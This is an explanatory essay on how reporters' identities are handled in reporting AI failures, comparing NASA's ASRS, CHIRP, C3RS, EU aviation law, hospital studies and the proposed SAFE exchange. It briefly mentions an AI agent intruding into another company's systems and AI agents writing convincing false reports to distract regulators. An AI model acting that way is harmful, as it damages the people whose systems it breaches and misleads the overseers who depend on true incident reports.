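# Named and anonymous reporting of AI failures

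## Who learns the reporter's name: open, confidential, pseudonymous and anonymous reports

Employees, outside testers, customers and people harmed by AI systems find many of the failures in those systems and report them to the developer, a regulator, a public database or the press. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Anyone who opens a channel for such reports has to decide whether reporters must identify themselves, and to whom.

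An online pharmacy's chatbot might recommend an adult's dose of a painkiller for a small child when a parent words a question in a certain way. That behaviour is a flaw, meaning a condition or behaviour of an AI system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has. If the parent doubts the answer and rings a doctor, the event is a near miss, because it could have caused harm but did not. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so the term covers both the near miss and the case where the child falls ill. Some sources use "incident" more narrowly. Sidhu and colleagues read the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" as resting mainly on harm that has happened and leaving out near misses.

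Suppose a woman who tests chatbots in her spare time finds the pharmacy flaw. If she writes to the developer under her own name and lets the company publish that name with the fix, the report is open. The developer knows who she is, and the public may learn it. If she gives her name on the promise that the developer will keep it from everyone else, including the pharmacy and her employer, the report is confidential. If she files under a screen name she has already used for a dozen reports, the report is pseudonymous, and the developer knows her track record but not her legal identity. If she uses a web form with no field for a name and leaves no other trace, the report is anonymous, and nobody else knows who wrote it, including the developer.

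Verified anonymity adds one proven fact about the reporter to an anonymous report. If the tester worked for the developer, she could prove this without revealing which employee she was.

Disputes about anonymity often confuse whether the public learns the reporter's name with whether the recipient does. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the name but the public does not. GitHub, the code-hosting company, has a confidentiality policy for people who report security bugs. Because "both identifying and non-identifying information can put a researcher at risk", it limits what it shares with third parties and notifies the researcher before sharing even the substance of a report.

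De-identification goes a step further by removing names and telling details after a report has arrived. It differs from anonymity because someone received the name first and could leak it or have to give it to a court. Deleting a name also doesn't always hide the person. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, warns that rare combinations of categories can be enough to identify someone. How well an unnamed reporter is hidden depends on the size of the anonymity set, the group of people who could have written the report as far as an observer can tell. If only three engineers knew that their company had skipped a safety test, an unsigned report about it has an anonymity set of three.

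### What reporters risk

Insiders (current and former staff and contractors) have the most to fear from their employer. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, across 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. The whistleblowers were punished for reporting in 57–67% of cases (the range allows for missing information). Their careers suffered in 43–57%, and four people received death threats. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. The lists favour famous cases, and people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous, so the share who seek anonymity is almost certainly higher among whistleblowers in general. The retaliation figure may be too high for whistleblowers in general, because a case is more likely to become famous if the whistleblower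 was dismissed.

Beri and Baker also argue that going public may deter an employer from retaliating, because once everybody knows who complained, outsiders can recognise a later dismissal as retaliation. This doesn't protect an employee whose name only the employer knows, who is just as exposed to retaliation but has no outsiders able to recognise it.

Some insiders may have no broken law to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol, which may be plainly risky but legal. A statute that protected only reports of lawbreaking would not protect an employee who reported such a release.

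Outside researchers depend on AI developers for access to the systems they test. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, examined seven major developers and found that none comprehensively protected good-faith testing. Their terms of service prohibited much of it, under threat of a ban or legal action. Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the brief, said in a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that researchers without ties to elite laboratories feared losing their accounts and their chances of a job at the same companies. The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend people who test and report in good faith. HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard version for AI research in January 2026.

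Leaving their names off a report gives these researchers limited protection, because a developer that hosts the model and keeps logs can search those logs for the quoted prompts and find the account that sent them.

Users and victims often have no job or account at stake, but they fear exposure. Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, interviewed 15 women and describe the case of a student they call Riya. Peers circulated sexually explicit images with her face edited in. She came under pressure to resign from her student organisations, and her mother told her to leave university. Riya wanted legal help but thought that a complaint would attract the press and provoke further retaliation. Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common such cases are, but *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) also states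 that most victims of image-based sexual abuse do not go to the police. This silence matters beyond the individual case because developers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects unless the affected people report them, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

Strict anonymity would do little for Riya, because her face is in the picture. A platform probably needs to know who she is to judge whether she consented, but nobody else does. Sultana and colleagues suggest that third parties could vouch for a victim's complaint, so that she can contest an image without identifying herself publicly.

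### What a name does for the recipient

The most common use of a reporter's name is to let the recipient ask questions. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts. Reporters wanted short forms, but developers wanted to know the model, its version, the product through which the reporter had reached it and the reporter's location. Most of the forms collected only the model's name or left the rest to free text, so someone has to get the missing details afterwards. But this only requires a working reply address, which a pseudonymous reporter can supply.

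A name also lets the recipient check whether the reporter was in a position to know. Anyone can test the pharmacy flaw by typing in the question, so the reporter's identity adds almost nothing. But a claim that managers ignored an internal warning rests on the reporter's word until somebody produces documents, and a recipient who cannot tell an employee from a stranger repeating gossip has little to go on. Verified anonymity is meant for claims like this.

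A recipient who knows who sent a false report can close the sender's account, withhold payment or, for a deliberate lie, go to court. A screen name is a weaker deterrent, but a reporter who has built a good record under one can lose it by cheating. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) expects false reports to become a bigger problem as AI agents get better at writing convincing ones, and warns that attackers could use them to distract regulators from real incidents. Beri and Baker are less worried about the number of false tips. They argue that false tips weaken compliance only if they succeed, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has less reason to obey the rules. Their point about incentives is sound, but somebody still has to read the tips. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people, though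 a true tip can go unrewarded because an award requires a sanction. Critics whom Beri and Baker cite call the office handling the tips badly understaffed for the volume.

Credit and payment both need a recipient, but the recipient's legal name doesn't always have to be public. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, ranks its contributors on a leaderboard to encourage submissions, and a leaderboard can list screen names. Paying an unnamed reporter is harder, because the sender usually has to know where the money goes. A lawyer who knows the reporter's name can act as an intermediary without revealing it, as Beri and Baker recommend for anonymous tips to a future AI whistleblower office.

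### Fear of identification and Wei and Heim's framework

Wei and Heim (2025) give the fullest treatment of these choices for AI in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, rail and healthcare, and found that fear of identification and possible reprisals is a primary reason individuals do not report. They also cite evidence that a lack of confidentiality may affect both how many incidents people report and which types.

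Reports of near misses are probably the most easily lost. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Serious harm can come to light in other ways, such as through an injured person or a lawsuit. A near miss may have only one witness, who may also be the person who made the mistake. If that witness keeps quiet, the channel still receives reports, but of events that people would have heard about anyway.

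Fear of reporting persists even in systems where only the reporters know who they are, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. Legal protection may matter as much as anonymity. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its policy goal;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
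- whether it covers safety, rights or security;
- how far a risk must have developed, from a latent hazard to actual harm;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who knows the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does afterwards.

When they coded 30 articles on AI incident reporting against this list, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity at all.

The first choice, between learning and accountability, limits the sixth. A system for learning collects accounts of what went wrong so that people can prevent it from happening again. A system for accountability holds somebody responsible, through penalties or orders to fix the problem. Few systems manage both, because an engineer who expects to be fined for what she admits will not volunteer it. This is one reason NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs aviation's best-known voluntary reporting system.

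To decide when reports should be anonymous, Wei and Heim first consider who the reporter is and how likely that person thinks retaliation is. They consider anonymity warranted when the goal is accountability and the reporters include people outside the chain of responsibility for the incident, such as citizens, third parties and some employees. They also consider it warranted for independent databases. A system designed for learning can take reports from employees inside that chain confidentially or even openly, but only with added protections or assurances. In the industries studied, companies that are legally required to report mostly do so openly or confidentially, though the literature on this is thin. Wei and Heim also note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up difficult or impossible, which may hinder accountability.

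So anonymity both helps and obstructs accountability. These claims are compatible if the report only has to start an inquiry. A regulator that can demand records may take an unsigned tip about a skipped safety test and order the company to produce the test results, without needing anything more from the tipster. A public database can't demand records, so an unsigned claim submitted without evidence may go no further. Wei and Heim also exclude whistleblowing because, they say, it often serves legal compliance and largely yields information about things other than incidents. Their conclusions therefore apply only loosely to the insiders in Beri and Baker's cases.

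### The cost of checking: an invented example

Allowing anonymity also requires extra staff time. Suppose one developer requires all reporters to give their names and a similar developer does not. At both, triage, the initial sorting of reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent, takes two hours per report.

| | Named channel | Anonymous channel |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 300 |
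| Valid reports | 40 | 60 |
| Hours of checking | 200 | 600 |
| Hours per valid report | 5 | 10 |

On average, a valid report takes twice as many hours of work in the anonymous channel, but this average understates the work needed for each extra valid report. Moving from the first arrangement to the second adds 400 hours of work and 20 valid reports, so each extra valid report takes 20 hours.

Whether the 20 reports justify that time depends first on what they contain. Half a working week is reasonable for a flaw that could poison a child and far too long for a complaint about a chatbot's rude replies. The time is also easier to justify if the extra reports come from frightened insiders or describe near misses that nobody would have reported under their own name. If they repeat what named reporters have already sent in, the time is wasted.

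Rejecting invalid reports faster changes the calculation more than anything else. If staff can dismiss an invalid report in 15 minutes but still spend two hours on each valid one, the named channel takes 95 hours and the anonymous channel takes 180. Each extra valid report from the anonymous channel then takes a little over four hours.

Limited staff time favors the named channel. A team with only 200 hours can check 100 of the 300 anonymous reports, and if it takes them in random order, it will find about 20 valid ones, half as many as the named channel would have given it. If somebody sends the anonymous channel another 300 fake, machine-written reports that each take the full two hours to check, the staff time needed for each extra valid report rises from 20 hours to 50.

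## Aviation: NASA's confidential reporting system and the attempts to copy it

Pilots, flight attendants, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States report their mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. They put their names on their reports, and NASA later returns the part of the form with the name and keeps no copy. American railroads have copied the system with mixed success, and in August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a similar one for AI.

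The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles Airport on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline, United, warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until 2018, said in an interview for *Safety through confidentiality*, published by the pilots' association AOPA, that United had also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which "said it didn't know what to do with the information".

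The FAA opened its own reporting programme in the spring of 1975. Connell says that after six months it had received no reports. The pilots' union told the FAA that it could not be the one to receive them and proposed NASA instead. A NASA paper from about 2002, *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, gives a similar explanation from the government's side, saying the FAA saw that pilots would not trust a system run by the agency that enforces the rules against them. NASA had no enforcement power, and its researchers wanted data on human error.

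According to Charles Billings, one of the system's founders, it received 1,464 reports in its first quarter under NASA. The switch to NASA as the recipient probably accounts for much of the difference, but the FAA's deputy administrator, James Dow, had also insisted on strong immunity for people who filed. Both changes happened at the same time, so the figures don't show how much each contributed.

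### One report, step by step

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, once flew through a corner of Class B airspace, the controlled zone around a busy airport, without clearance. He writes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that another radio call had drowned out the part of the controller's message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", so he thought he had permission. No harm resulted, and he reported the incident to ASRS.

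A pilot in that position fills in a form, online or on paper, which takes about half an hour. The identification strip at the top is for the pilot's name, address and telephone numbers, and the rest is for the circumstances of the flight and an account of what happened. NASA (2021) reproduces a copy of the form, which includes a promise in capitals that no record will be kept of the reporter's identity, and a warning not to use the form to report accidents or crimes.

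NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how staff handle each report. They stamp it with the date and time, and within five working days two analysts read it and decide how much more work it deserves. If it describes a hazard that other crews could meet, such as a confusing procedure or a faulty navigation aid, they send an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can act on it. NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard.

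An analyst may then telephone the pilot. In a case like Accascina's, she might ask which words he heard and what he would have done if the message had been complete. She adds his answers to the record. The analysts combine reports about the same event, code them by type and remove anything that could identify the people involved. For example, they can replace an airport's name with "ZZZ".

After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the pilot without keeping a copy and destroys the original report. The de-identified version may go into a public database. The report is therefore confidential until NASA returns the strip and anonymous afterwards, when NASA no longer has a name to leak or give to a court. Before then NASA could in principle leak the name, although the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the official circular that sets out the terms, records no breach of confidentiality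 under NASA's management.

Reports of accidents and crimes get none of this protection. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, with the names still attached.

### The terms of the immunity

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone under its flight rules, again except in cases of crimes or accidents. The FAA has also promised not to ask NASA for the reports.

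But the FAA may hear of the same violation from somebody else, perhaps a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. For that situation the circular adds a waiver of penalties. The FAA can still make a formal finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
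- it did not involve a criminal offence, an accident or an FAA action that discloses a lack of qualification or competence;
- no earlier FAA enforcement action has found her in violation of aviation law or regulations during the five years before the event;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

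The waiver does not mention revocation of a certificate. It leaves out air traffic controllers, who have a separate programme, and it does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot. It is also legally weaker than the ban on using the reports, because the FAA issued it in a circular that, by its own terms, lacks the force of law.

The fourth condition explains why NASA returns the strip instead of shredding it. NASA keeps no record of who filed a report, so the stamped strip is the pilot's proof that she filed in time, which she would not have if she had filed without a name. She needs to show it only if the FAA has already identified her some other way.

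### Why reporters give their names

Before ASRS began, NASA's Ames Research Center had started work on an "any mouse" (anonymous) reporting scheme modelled on a military one. The NASA paper's case for names is that they let investigators ask follow-up questions. Investigators can often reconstruct what an aircraft did from other records, but to learn why a pilot misheard a clearance, they have to ask the pilot.

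In 1976, contacting a reporter meant having a telephone number. Today, a pseudonymous reporter could give a reply address instead. The receipt is harder to replace because it has to show the FAA that a particular person filed a report.

Britain's counterpart to ASRS is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which began in 1982. A charity runs it with money from the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP)* (2024), an official notice to airspace users, says CHIRP does not accept anonymous reports because staff could not get further information from an unnamed reporter or tell her how the problem had been dealt with. But CHIRP's *Aviation Programme* says the charity does not "normally" accept anonymous reports, because it can't validate them. Once a problem has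 been resolved, CHIRP deletes everything connected with the reporter's identity.

Nobody has measured how many safety reports the policy keeps out. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) records 489 accepted safety reports and 63 rejected ones. Some of the 63 were incomplete and staff could not reach the reporter again, while others were about pay or quarrels with colleagues. CHIRP does not say how many were in each group. The figure also leaves out people who gave up when they saw that they had to give a name. Still, CHIRP runs its aviation programme with the equivalent of 2.2 full-time staff, who have little time for claims they can't check.

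CHIRP offers a rough test of how much immunity matters, because the official notice promises secrecy but does not waive penalties. About 65% of the accepted reports came from cabin crew, and the leading subjects included rosters, commercial pressure, company policies and fatigue. These are mostly complaints about how airlines treat their staff. Pilots file with ASRS partly to protect themselves after breaking a rule, though Connell put the share of reports that involve no infraction at about 42%. It seems likely that secrecy is enough to bring in complaints about an employer, but that people want something more before they will describe their own violations. The comparison is loose, since the two systems serve different countries and different mixes of jobs.

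### How many reports, and what they can show

NASA now expects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year. Its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew permission to collect them, estimates that 240 will arrive on paper, 18,660 will come through NASA's website and 107,100 will be forwarded by airlines. Only about 15% of the reports therefore fit the usual picture of ASRS, in which a pilot bypasses her employer and writes to NASA.

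The forwarded reports are first filed with airlines' own schemes. Many of these run under agreements between the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA that give the pilot some immunity. The NASA paper describes the drawbacks of such schemes. Staff may not tell their own company everything, fear of liability can distort an internal inquiry, and a company may be tempted to suppress findings that make it look bad. Forwarding reports to NASA lets other airlines learn from them, which fixes the fault that contributed to the TWA crash, but it doesn't help a pilot who is afraid of her employer.

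Processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 each. The cost is this low because NASA doesn't investigate them. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency doesn't verify or validate the reports, and leaves that to the authorities it informs. Spending two hours checking each report, as the developer in the previous section's invented example did, would cost more than $24.

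As reports have increased, NASA has issued fewer alerts per report. In the system's first quarter, it issued 130 alert bulletins, about one for every 11 reports. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250. Many of the extra reports may describe hazards that the authorities already know about. Funding may also be a factor. Connell said in 2018 that the system's budget had been flat since 1997.

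Voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what goes wrong, and the NASA paper warns against treating them as statistics, however many there are. In February 2026 airline and air taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports and mechanics filed 260, but this does not mean that pilots met 18 times as many hazards. CHIRP noticed unusually few reports in the winter of 2023–24 and attributed this partly to pay negotiations, during which airline staff tend to wait before reporting. A rise in reports about a piece of equipment could mean that it has become more dangerous, that a newsletter has drawn attention to it, or that another airline has begun to forward its files.

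Analysts pick the reports that go into the public database, which adds a second layer of selection. Connell put the share they pick at about 7%.

None of this matters much when the purpose is to discover that a hazard exists, because that doesn't require knowing what fraction of pilots encountered it. Pilots flying over the California desert reported blinding glare from the mirrors of a solar power plant that the FAA had approved. ASRS issued an alert, the state's energy commission learned of the problem, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

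### Railroads: a copy that needs the employer's consent

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for the US Federal Railroad Administration. Railroad employees can report a close call without facing discipline if nobody was hurt, no hazardous material escaped and they did not break the law on purpose, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2025). NASA expects about 4,000 of these reports a year, all sent directly by employees.

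Few railroads take part. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put the number at 23 out of nearly 800 in August 2022. *Class I railroads must join confidential close call reporting system*, an undated opinion article in Trains, puts it at more than 25, including Amtrak. That would still be only about 3% of railroads. The largest freight railroads promised to join after a derailed train released toxic gas in eastern Ohio in February 2023. By September 2025, BNSF and Norfolk Southern had launched trials, but none of the largest freight railroads had fully joined.

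In August 2026, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Participating Railroads* still listed Norfolk Southern's programme as a pilot. The month before, the agency had published *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026), a study of one large freight railroad's trial. The study was meant to document how the railroad had set up the scheme and suggest improvements, so it did not test whether accidents fell.

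There is some evidence that accidents fall after railroads join C3RS. CBS News reports a 2024 analysis by the regulator that found railroads had about 20% fewer accidents and incidents per million train miles after joining, compared with a 3% drop at other railroads over the same period. But railroads choose whether to join, and those willing to show their close calls to outsiders may already have been working hard on safety, so C3RS may not be responsible for the whole gap.

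The railroads complained that the programme was cumbersome and no better than their own internal processes, according to a news summary republished by the locomotive engineers' union, BLET (2025). They may be right that it was cumbersome, but an internal process can fail to warn other companies. In 1974, United's internal process worked well, but the TWA crew never heard of the warning.

I think it's less the paperwork than the need for consent that has slowed C3RS down.

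Pilots who file with ASRS worry about penalties from the FAA, which could waive them for the whole country at once. Railroad staff also fear discipline from their employer, so C3RS works through agreements between the regulator and individual railroads. Staff at a railroad that won't sign get no protection from discipline.

### Regulation 376/2014: protection by law

European Union Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, controllers and other aviation staff to report listed types of safety occurrence within 72 hours, normally to the organisation they work for. Employers and national authorities must also run channels for voluntary reports of other safety issues.

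The reporter's name is usually known inside the company, so the rules protect reporters by restricting what authorities and employers may do. National authorities may not record personal details in their occurrence databases. Subject to national criminal law, member states may not bring proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they learn of only through a report. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. These protections do not apply to wilful misconduct, or to a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure to take the care the situation plainly required. Each state must also designate a body that staff can complain to if an employer breaks the rules.

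American pilots can keep their names from their airlines by reporting directly to NASA. European pilots usually can't keep their names from their airlines, but they have a legal claim against an airline that punishes them for reporting. That protection depends on whether the responsible authority and the courts enforce the rule against punishment.

### SAFE: a proposal for AI security incidents

On 4 August 2026 the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, announced a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that includes NVIDIA, Cisco and Hugging Face, wrote it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a precedent. SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, look for safeguards that fail repeatedly and turn the findings into advice.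 The pharmacy chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose would probably fall outside its scope because the error involves no security breach. The plan was still open for public comment in August 2026.

The intended participants include AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud and tool providers, operators of critical infrastructure and independent researchers, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). An outside researcher could therefore take part as an individual, but the Linux Foundation's announcement describes no way for an employee to report an incident that her company would rather keep quiet. The reporting deadlines apply to organisations, whereas ASRS is built around reports from individuals.

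The source of a SAFE report might not stay secret for long either. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security limits. By then customers and the public would often know which company was involved, so confidentiality would mainly cover the details the company gives to the exchange. SAFE might also publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended configurations where its organisers consider this appropriate.

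The comparison with ASRS is weaker than the announcement implies. ASRS excludes accidents, and NASA gives no confidentiality to people who report them, although the Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents. SAFE would take in breaches that have already exposed customers' data, which are more like a crash than like Accascina's brush with restricted airspace.

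Accascina supports the idea of SAFE but objects that it has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run the exchange, with governments and standards bodies admitted only as "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation answers that no single vendor or part of the industry should control the findings. That guards against one company dominating the others, but not against companies acting on a shared interest, such as keeping embarrassing failures quiet. Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific risks, but would not alone decide whether publication is safe.

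Pilots file reports because doing so gives them limited immunity. In the comments under Accascina's article, a reader named Justin Philip Flores doubted that lawmakers or voters would offer the same to AI companies. He added that controllers and military radar operators can see an aircraft whether or not its pilot reports anything, while the public learns of many AI failures only when the developer chooses to disclose them. Unlike a pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace, a developer whose model misbehaved on its own servers often has no good reason to think that anyone else noticed.

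Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least offer a common system of record where none exists. That would benefit the industry as a whole, but it gives no single company a reason to go first. The draft doesn't offer immunity as an incentive either. TinyFish's newsletter article *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft as providing that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so the records a company preserves for SAFE could be used as evidence against it.

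One of Flores's own examples shows that his argument about visibility is incomplete. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion that came from OpenAI, five days before OpenAI disclosed it. When an AI agent breaks into somebody else's system, the victim can notice the failure, as a radar operator can in aviation. A developer that expects the victim to speak up has a reason to report first. This incentive doesn't apply to failures that stay inside one company.

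The immunity problem also changes if the reporter is a person rather than a company. The FAA's waiver protects the pilot but not the airline. Lawmakers could likewise protect an engineer who reports a near miss and leave her company fully liable, which would be easier to defend to voters than an amnesty for AI developers. But an AI engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend. She risks losing her job, so the protection would have to bind her employer, as Regulation 376/2014 does in European aviation.

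## Hospitals: what happened when staff could report errors without a name

Hospital staff who report a mistake are often describing their own work, or a colleague's, to their employer. Most errors are never reported on hospital incident forms. In the early 2000s, several hospitals and clinics let staff leave their names off, and researchers counted the reports. The number of reports usually rose, especially for near misses, but unsigned reports left out more details. In almost every study, several other things changed at the same time, so the effect of anonymity itself is hard to isolate.

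### The claim of 54% more reports

*Evaluation of an Anonymous System to Report Medical Errors in Pediatric Inpatients* (Taylor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2007) covers an infant intensive care unit and a general medical unit at a children's hospital in Seattle. Software vendors still use the study to sell anonymous reporting. Sentact's *Anonymous Incident Reporting Software for Healthcare* (2026) cites it for 54% more error reports and three times as many near-miss reports.

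For three months in 2003, doctors and nurses on the two units could report an error by clicking an icon on a ward computer and filling in two text boxes, one for the event and one for what happened to the patient. The form did not ask for the reporter's name or whether they were a doctor or a nurse. Three paediatricians read each report and decided whether it described an error. They did the same with the ordinary incident reports from the same units for the same months in each year from 1999 to 2002.

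Staff reported 131 errors on the anonymous form, or 2.41 for every 100 patient-days (a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day), compared with 2.40 on the old forms. The 54% figure appears only when the researchers leave out reports about mislabelled laboratory specimens, which made up about a third of the old reports.

| Reports per 100 patient-days | 1999–2002 | 2003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
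| All errors, old forms against anonymous form | 2.40 | 2.41 | almost none |
| All errors, counting both channels in 2003 | 2.40 | 2.87 | up about 20% |
| Errors without mislabelled specimens | 1.56 | 2.41 | up 54% |
| Near misses without mislabelled specimens | about 0.2 | about 0.6 | up threefold |

Excluding the specimen reports is reasonable. The hospital had been running a campaign to log labelling mistakes, laboratory staff had written most of those reports, and the new form was meant for the doctors and nurses on the two units. But a hospital that buys anonymous software hoping for 50% more reports should know that the total in Seattle, including specimen reports, rose by much less.

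On the medical unit, the anonymous rate was 77% higher than the old one, but the rise in intensive care was smaller and could have been due to chance. The increase in near-miss reports is more reliable because it held on both units and against each of the four earlier years. Staff reported 33 near misses in three months, compared with an average of about 11 in the same months of earlier years. Ten of the 33 could have killed or permanently injured a patient, including two tenfold overdoses of morphine.

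Anonymity seems to have changed the number of reports more than their severity. Serious errors made up 15.3% of the anonymous reports and 14.7% of the earlier ones, though the numbers were too small to rule out a real difference.

Taylor and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of anonymity from that of an easier form. Staff had also been trained, and members of the research team had come to the units to promote reporting. The researchers suspect that having such people on site may matter more than the details of any reporting system. Most errors still went unreported. If the old forms caught between 1% and 10% of errors, as earlier estimates suggested, the new rate would be between 1.5% and 15%.

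### Larger rises, and a trial with comparison units

Other before-and-after studies found much larger increases. A paediatric practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, received five error reports in the year before it introduced an anonymous, non-punitive system and 216 in the two and a half years after, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Anonymous non-punitive error reporting can boost reporting frequency*. Taylor and colleagues cite an adult intensive care unit where unsigned paper forms brought in about ten times as many reports as the hospital's standard system.

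Both places started with almost no reports, so a large multiple was easy to reach. The Charlotte practice also set up a safety team that analysed each error and recommended changes, and safety advocates promoted the scheme in the intensive care unit. Some of the increase in Charlotte may be due to staff learning that someone would now read their reports.

A controlled study addresses part of this problem by also following similar units that make no change. Very few such studies exist. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked for rigorous studies of ways to increase incident reporting. Its review, *Are interventions to improve clinical incidence reporting effective?*, found only four, of which one had a control group and three tracked reporting over time. Reporting rose significantly in two of the four, and the reviewers drew no conclusions for practice.

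Evans (2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals about what kept them from reporting. Many doctors did not know what to report or how, and staff largely saw reporting as the nurses' job. Researchers then tried a package of changes in ten hospital units and compared the results with ten control units. They cut the form from three pages to one, opened a telephone line, gave staff more feedback and sent reports first to a patient safety manager, because staff feared that some nurse managers used reports against them. They also reminded staff that they could leave their names off, which some had already been doing.

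On the wards, reports rose by about 60 per 10,000 bed-days more than in the comparison units. They rose by about 40 per 10,000 attendances in emergency departments, and reporting in intensive care did not improve. Unsigned reports rose by about 20 per 10,000 bed-days and attendances combined, so they probably made up less than half of the increase. Staff could already report anonymously, but they reported much more once other things changed, and many of them signed their reports.

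About 18% of the unsigned reports concerned matters that often implicate line managers, such as clinical management, compared with 12% of the signed ones. In the three hospitals where only one unit had received the package, nobody filed an unsigned paper form. So few people there could have filed one that staff may have thought leaving off their names would not protect them, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

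### Barach and Small's objections

*Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (Barach and Small, 2000) makes the standard case against anonymous reporting in medicine. Barach and Small reviewed 25 reporting systems outside medicine, in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Of the 12 they list, ten were confidential and two anonymous. Drawing partly on O'Leary and Chappell, they object that analysts can't ask an unnamed reporter follow-up questions, that unsigned reports may be unreliable, and that nobody can guarantee anonymity in some situations. They add that anonymity fits poorly with the accountability expected of professionals. Still, they would consider anonymity for a new system, at least until staff trust the system and see practical results.

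The best test of the follow-up objection comes from doctors' practices rather than hospitals. *Event Reporting to a Primary Care Patient Safety Reporting System* (2004) describes a system that Fernald, Pace and colleagues ran for 475 clinicians and staff at 33 practices in Colorado. They could file an anonymous report, which had 17 questions, or a confidential one, which asked only for a name, a telephone number, a good time to call and a brief description. A researcher interviewed most of the people who used the confidential form, much as NASA's analysts telephone pilots, and the system deleted their contact details within ten days. The interviewers completed 84% of the follow-ups they attempted.

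Of the 608 reports that the team could classify, 399 were confidential and 209 anonymous. Coders lacked at least one detail they needed in 67% of the anonymous reports, compared with 50% of the completed confidential ones (those whose follow-up was finished or unnecessary). The gap was widest for events involving a problem with a practice's systems. Coders could not identify the specific problem in 44% of the anonymous reports of such events, compared with 23% of the completed confidential ones. They could not tell who took part in the event in 27% of anonymous reports, compared with 11% of completed confidential ones. Both kinds of report described about the same levels of harm.

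Follow-up helped, but half of the confidential reports were still missing information afterward. Fernald and colleagues conclude that confidential reports are better for understanding how an error happened, and that anonymous ones may be enough to spot a pattern worth investigating. However, reporters chose whether to report confidentially or anonymously, and practices received $50 for each completed interview, so the two groups of reports may have differed in other ways.

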